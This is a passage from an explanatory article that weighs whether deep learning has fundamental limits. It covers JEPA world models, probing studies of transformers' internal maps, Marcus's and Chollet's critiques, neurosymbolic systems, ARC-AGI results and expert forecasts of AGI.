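V-JEPA 2 guards against collapse through the copy of the encoder in step 4. Backpropagation never adjusts the copy, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the encoder's own. This works in practice, though researchers don't fully understand why. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use a more direct method, which adds a penalty to the training error:

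loss = squared distance between predicted and actual encoding + λ × departure of the encodings from a bell-shaped cloud

If every encoding were the same, the first term would be zero, but the second would be large because the encodings would form a single point instead of a cloud that spreads equally in all directions. The lowest total therefore requires encodings that are both predictable and varied. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms and is the only setting that needs careful tuning, compared with six in the most similar earlier method.

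Both systems stay within deep learning, and even their encoders and predictors are transformers. The training objective is what changes.

### Robots that plan with encodings

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder's weights and used less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm to train a new predictor to predict the next encoding from the current one and a movement of the arm.

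A person gives the system a picture of the goal. The planner samples 800 possible movements, predicts the encoding each would lead to, and samples again around the best ones. After ten rounds, the arm makes the movement whose predicted encoding is closest to that of the goal, and the planner starts again from the new camera image.

The team tested this in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The table gives success rates over ten trials in one of the laboratories. Octo imitates recorded robot movements, and Cosmos predicts by generating video.

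| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 50% | 10% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan each movement, while Cosmos took four minutes despite considering only a tenth as many candidates. That supports LeCun's claim that generating every pixel wastes effort. But the tasks were short, and the team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. For the pick-and-place tasks, they also supplied pictures of the intermediate stages. Predictions became less accurate the further ahead the system looked.

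Octo and Cosmos were not the strongest possible rivals either. In 2025 Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes not in its training data. The robot's control network began as a model pre-trained on images and text, so knowledge from language data may be more useful to robots than LeCun's argument suggests.

LeWorldModel is a small JEPA with 15 million weights. It trains on one graphics chip in a few hours and plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than a system based on a large pre-trained image network. Maes and colleagues also measured its "surprise", the gap between what it predicted and what happened. Surprise rose sharply when an object in a simulated scene jumped to a new place, but not significantly when an object changed colour. However, all the tests were simulations, planning worked only over short periods, and the model did worse than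 older ones on the simplest task, moving between two rooms. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that later preprints from LeCun's circle similarly supported the training objective but showed that current models are brittle.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to pursue this approach at a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs). It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). It had about a dozen employees at the time, according to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that in September Michael Rabbat, an AMI vice-president, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss products.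 So the public evidence for JEPA still consists mainly of video recognition and short robot tasks. It shows that predicting encodings is an efficient way to learn some physics, but not that LLMs can't learn the same things.

### Do language models build world models anyway?

The usual reply to LeCun is that predicting text can produce a world model as a by-product. For instance, the best way to predict the next move in a written record of a game may be to keep track of the board.

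In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the transformer's internal activity. The probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26% when the transformer was untrained. Li's team also edited the internal activity to represent a different position, and the transformer's predictions changed to moves that were legal in the new position. The second result is more important because a probe might pick up information that the transformer never uses.

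Adam Karvonen found a similar internal board in a chess-playing transformer in 2024. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a linear formula could estimate the latitude and longitude of places around the world from the internal activity of Llama 2, an ordinary LLM, as it processed their names. The formula accounted for about 90% of the variation in location. Gurnee and Tegmark did not show that the model relies on these coordinates when it answers questions about geography.

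The best-known evidence on the other side is *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), in which Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. One model learned from shortest routes and found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys. Another learned from random routes. The team then forced the models to make unexpected turns.

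| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns forced | 10% forced | 75% forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Random wanderings | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The figures are the share of journeys that stayed on real streets and reached the destination. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by each model's routes. Even the map from the random-wandering model had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

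In a related test on real LLMs, GPT-4 solved all the simple seating puzzles it was given. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. A system that represented the possible arrangements accurately would have judged the further clue the same way both times.

The taxi result looks different after a reanalysis, which found that the random-wandering model had a good map and used it. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the model's internal activity instead of its routes, and could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also changed the model's internal representation of the taxi's position to a different intersection. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then usually chose the right turn for the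 new location.

The model's errors came mostly from losing track of which intersection it was at. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, and on long, unusual journeys the signal for the current intersection weakens until the pattern for a different one can become stronger. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, success on detours rose from 63% to 72%, but more than a quarter of the journeys still failed.

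The reanalysis does not change the conclusion about the shortest-path model, for which the same method could reliably identify only 13% of intersections. This matters for LLMs because human writing may be more like the shortest paths, since people usually publish the finished argument and leave out their failed attempts. Training by trial and error, as in reasoning models, may supply some of what is missing.

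Beckmann and colleagues also provide some support for LeCun. They compared two small models trained on the same random routes, one of which also had to predict its own next internal state, much as a JEPA predicts encodings. A probe recovered 95% of street connections from the model with this extra task and 82% from the other. But the two handled detours almost equally well, with success rates of 78.5% and 77.5%. Since both were transformers that predicted the next token, LeCun's idea might be added to language models as an extra training objective, without replacing them.

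Two other results favour LeCun's side. In 2025 three of the taxi researchers and a colleague, Peter Chang, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits well, but when they trained it further to output the forces on the planets, the formulas that best described its answers were not Newton's law of gravity and changed from one sample to another. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, LeCun and Randall Balestriero reported in October 2026 that a small model trained on good data formed a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. This suggests that size is an inefficient substitute for the right data, though an LLM's worse picture of the world could still be good enough for most work.

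Strong evidence shows that networks trained only to predict sequences can form internal models of simple worlds and use them. The accuracy and reliability of these models seem to depend at least as much on the training data as on the training objective, so better data, a smaller change than a new architecture, might improve them.

### Marcus on rules and variables

Marcus's argument is older than LLMs. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he distinguished learning associations from learning a rule that contains a variable, a placeholder that can stand for anything. The rule "output = x" works for every x, including values nobody has tried.

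One of Marcus's experiments shows why this is hard for a simple network. He trained it to copy binary numbers but used only even ones, which end in 0:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1010 | 1010 |
| Training | 0100 | 0100 |
| Test | 1111 | 1110 |

Most people who study the examples would answer 1111. The network has separate weights for each output digit, so learning to copy the first three digits doesn't help it copy the fourth. The correct fourth digit was 0 in every training example, and the network learned to output 0 there.

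Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found a similar failure in 2018. They trained LSTMs to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The networks learned the word "jump" only by itself and other verbs in combinations, and they got only about 1% of the new combinations with "jump" right. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer on a long series of small artificial languages in which the meanings of words kept changing, and it made almost no errors on the same test. The new training method fixed what had looked like a basic defect of neural networks, but the transformer still failed when the correct answer was longer than any in its training.

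Reasoning models also failed on longer problems in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. The researchers gave them the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and a program of a few lines can solve it for any n. The models solved small stacks, but their accuracy had collapsed by ten discs, or 1,023 moves, even when the prompt contained the method. Marcus took this as confirmation that the models could not reliably execute a rule.

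Alex Lawsen objected that the study's largest stacks required more text than the models could output. When he asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, several leading models wrote a correct one. His result shows that the models could state the general rule, including its variable, even though Shojaee's shows that they could not reliably apply it step by step a thousand times. Most people couldn't do that either, but Marcus thinks people are too low a standard here, since ordinary computers have followed such rules perfectly for decades.

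In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus called for hybrid systems that combine learning with explicit symbols, a large store of prior knowledge, and models of the situation they are reasoning about. He therefore agrees with LeCun that AI needs world models, but wants part of their content in a form that a program can look up and reason about exactly.

### Chollet's search over programs

François Chollet starts from a similar diagnosis but puts more weight on learning from few examples. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He also distinguishes two kinds of abstraction. The first, which deep learning does well, is judging how similar things are on a continuous scale, as in recognising a face. The second is finding an exact shared structure, as when a programmer notices that two pieces of code do the same job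 and replaces them with one general function.

For the second kind, Chollet proposes program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that reproduces all the examples. Suppose three pairs of coloured grids illustrate an unknown transformation. The computer can check whether the program "rotate the grid, then recolour the largest shape" reproduces all three. If so, the program will apply exactly the same steps to a fourth grid. A neural network might not apply the same transformation to a fourth grid, even if its millions of weights have been adjusted to fit the three examples.

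Searching for programs is difficult because there are so many candidates. With 100 basic operations, there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, programs of five steps. If a neural network could narrow each step to five plausible operations, only 5⁵, or 3,125, would remain. Chollet therefore wants deep learning to guide the search, while the programs hold the knowledge. Such a system would go beyond deep learning if its abilities came mainly from the search and a growing library of programs.

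LLMs have made program search practical in a different way, because they can write plausible programs directly. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), an LLM proposes changes to a program, ordinary software runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, compared with 49 using Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Some of the stronger entries on Chollet's test, ARC-AGI, have also used LLMs to write candidate programs. This supports his view that searching over programs is useful, but the LLM supplies most of the ideas, so these systems are closer to a new way of using LLMs than to the design he had in mind.

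### Networks with symbolic tools

A code interpreter is the most common symbolic tool. If someone asks an LLM to multiply two 20-digit numbers, it can write a one-line program. The surrounding software pauses the model, runs the program, adds the result to the model's input and lets it continue. The interpreter applies the rules of arithmetic exactly, whatever the numbers are. The network only has to recognise when to use a rule and write it down, even if it can't carry out the rule reliably itself.

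Proof systems divide the work between neural networks and symbolic methods in various ways. In AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind published in 2024, the symbolic side does much of the work. A symbolic engine deduces everything it can from a geometry problem. If it gets stuck, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the engine tries again. The full system solved 25 of 30 Olympiad problems. The engine alone solved 14, or 18 with human-written rules for adding points. Shiven Sinha and colleagues later solved 21 without any neural network by combining similar symbolic methods with an algebraic technique from the 1970s.

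AlphaProof, another DeepMind system from 2024, relied more on its network. At each point in a proof, the checker Lean lists the statements that remain to be proved. The network proposes a next step, and Lean either applies it and updates the list or reports an error. A tree search explores the promising branches, and the network trains on the successful proofs. After people translated the problems into Lean's language, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry together reached silver-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

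A year later, reasoning models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary English and no proof checker, so the symbolic component that had seemed essential in 2024 was no longer necessary at that level. Proof checkers became useful again for the research proofs of 2026, which are often too long for people to check quickly. But a checker such as Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intended.

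### Whose success is it?

Marcus says these systems vindicate him. In a July 2025 essay on OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, he pointed out that both did much better with tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, Grok 4 scored about 25% without tools and 39% with them. But the tools included web search as well as a code interpreter, so some of the gain may have come from looking up facts.

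Marcus is right that exact symbolic operations make AI systems more reliable. Many deep-learning enthusiasts once expected networks to make symbolic tools unnecessary, but developers would have little reason to supply a code interpreter if networks could calculate perfectly. Marcus also argued that deep learning had to become one component among several in a different kind of architecture. Tool use is much weaker evidence for that claim, because LLMs learned to use tools through ordinary training, and the network still decides what to prove or calculate, writes the program and interprets the result.

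Removing one component at a time is a fair way to judge which contributes most. Without its network, AlphaGeometry still solved nearly half the problems. AlphaProof without its network would have had no proofs to check, while the 2025 models won gold without the checker. Symbolic methods therefore contributed most in a narrow field where people had already worked out good rules, and less as the range of problems grew. No system that keeps its knowledge in explicit symbols and uses them to direct its reasoning has outperformed an LLM with tools across many subjects. Such a result would support Marcus's stronger claim.

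Robotics may combine world models with symbolic reasoning. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses the LeWorldModel design to predict the results of whole robot skills, and combines learned and symbolic abstractions to plan longer tasks. If the symbols only organise what the networks have learned, this approach is also a change within deep learning.

The question remains open for work that has no tool equivalent to Lean. No program can check whether a negotiator has understood the other side or a manager has judged a colleague fairly. In such work, an AI system has to rely on whatever model of people and events its network has learned, and the errors that Vafa and Marcus describe would be harder to catch.

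## How well have experts judged deep learning's limits, and what do they expect now?

Many predictions about what deep learning would and wouldn't achieve are now old enough to check. Gary Marcus is the most useful sceptic to check, because he usually names the task he expects AI to fail at and sometimes adds a date and a wager. Among the optimists, Geoffrey Hinton and several builders of self-driving cars gave dates for the successes they expected. Both sides have made bad mistakes, the sceptics mostly about what deep learning could ever do and the optimists mostly about how soon it would change everyday work.

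### Marcus's list of 2018

In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) listed ten weaknesses of the method. He qualified most of them with "thus far" and did not expect deep learning to disappear, so much of the list describes the systems of the time. But he also made firmer judgements about which problems deep learning could not solve.

| Claim in 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" | Its largest gains came later |
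| It has "little to offer" on common-sense problems | LLMs answer his examples |
| It can't learn a concept from a verbal definition | GPT-3 could by 2020 |
| It needs far more data than people do | Still true |
| Its workings are opaque | Still largely true |
| It is easily fooled | Better, but not solved |
| Disappointing driverless cars could bring "a sharp downturn" in AI | The cars disappointed, and AI boomed |

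He was most wrong about common sense. He asked whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as he knew, nobody had tried deep learning on such questions, and he took them as a sign that AI needed "entirely different sorts of tools". LLMs now answer them routinely. He also thought no training set could show how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, but the internet contains plenty of advice about bicycles.

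Marcus's error came from treating training on labelled examples as the normal case, since most deep networks in 2018 learned to classify examples that people had labelled. He did consider systems that learn without labels by predicting the next frame of a film, but saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". Two years later, GPT-3 came from the same approach, applied to predicting the next word of a text. Marcus correctly expected such systems to keep needing a lot of data and to remain hard to interpret.

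His example of learning from a definition was the "schmister", a sister aged between 10 and 21. A person who hears the definition once can say whether they have one. In a similar test in 2020, OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 the definition of an invented word and asked for a sentence using it, and the model usually produced a sensible one.

Marcus also proposed four challenges that he thought would push the field beyond learning from large labelled datasets. One was a science exam for 13- and 14-year-olds. The best of several hundred teams had scored 59% on a version of it in 2016. In 2019 the Allen Institute for AI passed 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams, mainly by adding pre-trained language networks such as BERT. Another challenge, building a robot that can put up a tent or assemble furniture from instructions, has proved much harder.

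Others shared Marcus's pessimism. He quotes François Chollet, who wrote in December 2017 that deep learning had reached diminishing returns on the problems it had transformed, such as vision and speech. That was fair for the ImageNet contest, which had little error left to remove, but it predicted the next decade poorly. Hinton, one of deep learning's inventors, was also too pessimistic. He told the news site Axios in 2017 that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, and Axios paraphrased him as saying that entirely new methods would probably be needed, but backpropagation still trains every leading model.

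The warning about driverless cars was half right. Argo AI, a self-driving company that Ford and Volkswagen had backed with billions of dollars, shut down in October 2022. But ChatGPT appeared the following month, and investment in AI grew faster than ever.

### The wall of 2022

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022), Marcus argued that scaling laws are observations that might not hold for ever, and that AI might already be "approaching a point of diminishing returns". His evidence included DeepMind tests in which larger models gained little on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also described a story that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3, in which someone absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink the mixture and die.

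Marcus's forecast about deep learning failed within a year. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, scored 86% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 70% for its predecessor, and was much better at everyday reasoning. The forecast looks better if it is applied only to pre-training. In late 2024 even Ilya Sutskever told a conference that pre-training as researchers knew it would end, and the largest gains of the next two years came from training models to reason and act. Marcus had said that scale alone would not fix models' weakness in reasoning, but he had expected the fix to require symbolic machinery, and it came instead from a change in how models were trained.

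He was also right that fluency would improve faster than reliability. In 2023 a New York court fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

His favourite evidence was NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987 that generates a new dungeon for every player. In a contest at the end of 2021, a program built on hand-written symbolic rules outscored the best deep-learning entry by about three to one. Deep learning had still not caught up in late 2024, when researchers tested language models on NetHack and the best got through less than 2% of the game.

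### Bets with deadlines

In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus replied with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, and offered to bet $100,000. He listed five things AI would not be able to do in 2029, and would lose if a single system did at least three:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motivation
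- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- turn any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Musk did not take the bet. In December 2024 Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a different bet with Marcus that had an earlier deadline. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if judges decide that AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They dropped the cooking task because neither man wanted the result to depend on robotics. The new tasks include mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing Pulitzer-calibre books and Nobel-calibre discoveries with little human help. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to charity;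 if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000) to break even.

Other forecasters were less confident. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning the 2027 bet, according to the site's *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Yet they also gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of his proposed achievements before 2030.

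Marcus's record on short deadlines is good. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, he doubted that by the end of 2025 AI would be able to master new video games within hours. The best evidence comes from a test released in March 2026 that uses unfamiliar games. Leading models scored under 1% that spring, and one scored over 60% in September, about eight months after the deadline, so his doubt was justified.

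Some optimists missed by a similar margin. *2025 in AI predictions* reports that Aidan McLaughlin, an AI researcher who posts as Aidan McLau, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven famous mathematical problems. None of the o-series models solved one, but another OpenAI model settled one in September 2026. The same list rates Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false.

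### Radiologists and self-driving cars

Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Inside Story also quotes him as saying "It might be ten years", a qualification that many retellings leave out.

Ten years later, the forecast has proved wrong as career advice. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to the economist Joshua Gans. The average radiologist's salary that year was $571,000, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the US government projects employment in the field to grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

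None of this measures how well computers read scans. Demand for scans is rising as the population ages, the number of training places limits the supply of radiologists, and a doctor is still responsible for the diagnosis. Gans gives a more relevant explanation, which is that deep learning has done well at detecting one thing when there are plenty of clean, labelled images. Most of radiology isn't like that, and somebody has to know what to look for before choosing a program to find it. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

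Self-driving cars followed a similar course. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Musk said in 2015 that they were two years away, and Marcus notes in his letter that Musk had said much the same every year since. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the general public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area, and later expanded to other cities. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues reported that Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a driver and had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had.

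This does not fully refute Marcus, who had doubted that the industry could reach safe driving by scaling alone. Waymo's cars use detailed maps and laser sensors as well as large networks, and they operate in chosen areas. Marcus was also right in 2022 when he guaranteed that Tesla would not ship, that year or the next, a car that could drive itself anywhere in any conditions.

Both forecasts assumed that systems that had done impressively well on common cases in demonstrations would soon handle rare ones. In medicine and driving, a system can't replace the human until it handles the rare cases too. This is a reason to expect delays between when an AI system does well on tests and when it is put to use, even if deep learning can eventually do the whole job.

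### ARC-AGI, a test that keeps changing

Chollet published the first version of his test, ARC-AGI, in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. His foundation, ARC Prize, now runs the test and replaces it with a new version when AI catches up.

| Version | What the solver has to do | Early AI scores | Later AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids | 0% (GPT-3, 2020), 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 75.7% and 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
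| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with rules that are harder to combine | Under 5% | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn an unfamiliar game without instructions | Under 1% | 62.7% and 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The first version lasted five years, the second about 11 months and the third little more than five.

People find the tasks fairly easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the first version's private tasks scored 97% and 98%. For the second version, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two solved it. This shows that people can solve every task, though a typical person might not score 100%.

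Chollet had predicted that bigger pre-trained models would not solve ARC-AGI-1, and he was right. The breakthrough came from o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. Chollet responded that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3" (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public examples, and the higher of its two scores took 172 times as much computing as the lower. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) puts the cost at roughly $2,000 a task. Models with pre-training but no reasoning still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so the gain came from adding reasoning.

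Progress on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, also depended on money. ARC Prize reported that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 contest, which limited spending, and that the best scored 24% at $0.20 a task. Nobody won the grand prize. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% at about $14 a task, about 70 times as much. Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, links the high scores on ARC-AGI-2 to the models of November and December 2025, which had become much better at writing and running code.

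ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which the player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. In May 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In one common failure, a model correctly noticed what an action did but drew the wrong conclusion from it about how the game worked. This is close to Yann LeCun's and Marcus's complaint that language models lack world models.

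Four months later, GPT-6 Astra nearly solved the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that its score depended heavily on the software around it. With the standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, its best score was 62.7%, for about $26,000. With software that preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long histories, its best was 99.9%, for about $19,000. Even at the setting with no extra reasoning, the second setup raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. The weights were the same in both cases, so much of what had looked like a weakness in the model came from how little of its reasoning the standard software kept.

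The result also bears on whether deep learning can learn from little experience. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions taken by those who finished each level. Its researchers expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it succeeded. Astra used fewer than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It did this without changing its weights, so the test doesn't show whether it would remember a game months later. The 99.9% run was also expensive, costing as much as nearly 1,500 human attempts at the rate ARC Prize paid its testers, about $12.78 per game before bonuses.

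Astra kept its notes in an algebra-like shorthand that it made up for each game, recording where objects were and which moves had to happen in what order. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product build and manipulate symbolic world models. It also counts against him, since a trained network apparently invented the symbols by itself. He was right that the ability's robustness remains "THE key question", especially since OpenAI has disclosed little about how Astra works. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a community entry had already scored 100% on the public games in July for $2,986, using a language model that could have a program written to simulate each game. Those games were open to inspection, which made them an easier target than the private ones.

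Chollet's own expectations also changed. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted the remark in October 2026, when it no longer reflected his views. In February 2026 he expected ARC-AGI-3 to last about a year, or less if companies trained for it directly. After Astra's result, he said that progress was twice as fast as he had forecast and brought forward his date for AGI, according to *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (Pixel Magazine, 2026).

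ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and clear goals, which much of life lacks. Each new version of the benchmark also starts with a low score whatever the state of the technology, because its designers choose tasks that current AI fails. The speed at which the score then rises is better evidence about deep learning's limits.

### Mathematics, and what still goes wrong

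Sceptical forecasts have been most wrong about mathematics. The fourth tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of unpublished problems, contains research-level problems that can take specialists weeks. When the tier was introduced in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

Those problems had known answers. In the same month, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop infinite speeds. The proof shows that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. An internal model stronger than Astra found the proof, and Astra translated it into a form that a computer could check.

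Genewein and colleagues list other results from 2026, including candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that certain logic puzzles can't be solved much faster than by brute force. They also mention a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with computer-checked proofs. Outside mathematics, AI found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system that would let a user gain unauthorised powers, and drafted fixes for them.

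The same systems do less well at ordinary office work on a computer. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of everyday programs, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Designers make such tests hard on purpose, and without scores for people it is difficult to say how far these results are below human ability. But an assistant that fails a quarter of its tasks needs supervision, even if it is good at mathematics. Evaluators also ranked Astra differently overall. Pixel Magazine notes that it came first of 268 models on Epoch AI's combined index, while Artificial Analysis scored it level with OpenAI's previous model and behind Claude Fable 5.1.

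Marcus suspected that Astra would do best where a computer can verify the answer. The scores only partly support him, because a computer can also check whether a program runs or a file is in the right folder. Long tasks with many small steps give a model more chances to make a mistake, and a proof checker catches errors that office software does not detect.

Marcus also wrote in September that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. He has a stake in the answer, and the judges may disagree. ARC-AGI-3 closely resembles the task about new video games, although its games are much simpler than commercial ones. The task about proofs requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, so a few famous results wouldn't be enough. Another task requires building a program from a description, so AI's translation of a 500,000-line program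 doesn't count, because it started from working code. With a year left, Marcus could win the bet even though AI has done things more impressive than most of the tasks.

### What the surveys asked

The most quoted poll on whether AI needs a new approach comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In March 2025, the AAAI reported that 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). About two-thirds of the respondents worked at universities. They chose to take part, so they may not represent the field, and few would have had much experience with reasoning models, which were only months old.

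In the largest poll, held in October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 authors from leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do human work. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a similar survey a year earlier, that date was 2060. Grace's team asked other respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the corresponding date was 2116. If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so the 69-year gap must come mostly from the wording. Single dates from such surveys therefore deserve little trust, but the 13-year shift between the two surveys on the same question shows how fast opinion was moving.

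More recent expert forecasts were also too cautious about mathematics. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from a panel it surveys regularly. The typical expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI did so ten months later. One early success can't refute a 60% forecast, but most people who thought success likely within a year would have given a higher figure for 2040.

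These polls all predate the events of September 2026, so they may be a poor guide to what researchers think now.

### What counts as a "current approach"?

Some industry leaders think the question is already settled. AGI Society quotes OpenAI president Greg Brockman as saying of AGI after Astra's release, "I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. Neither defined AGI, and both lead companies that sell the technology.

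Other leaders' statements are harder to classify as yes or no. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that scaled-up versions of existing systems would be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it, but he suspected one or two more breakthroughs were needed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he was about 90% confident of AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He thought more of the same training, plus what models learn from long prompts, might be enough even without continual learning. Sam Altman's bet on a new architecture is compatible with either view.

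Genewein and colleagues report a broad consensus that the current recipe is insufficient, which appears to agree with the AAAI poll, but they class many of the missing pieces as evolutions of the same paradigm. They also write that the likely design of a human-level system is "more concrete than ever". They think progress could continue without major obstacles until at least 2030, or could equally reach the current paradigm's natural limits by then.

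Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much the phrase "current approaches" covers:

| If "current approaches" means | People who doubt it is enough include |
|---|---|
| Larger pre-trained models and nothing else | Genewein and colleagues, Sutskever, LeCun, Sutton, Marcus |
| LLMs with any new training, memory or tools | LeCun, Sutton, Marcus |
| Any many-layered network trained to reduce its error | Marcus |

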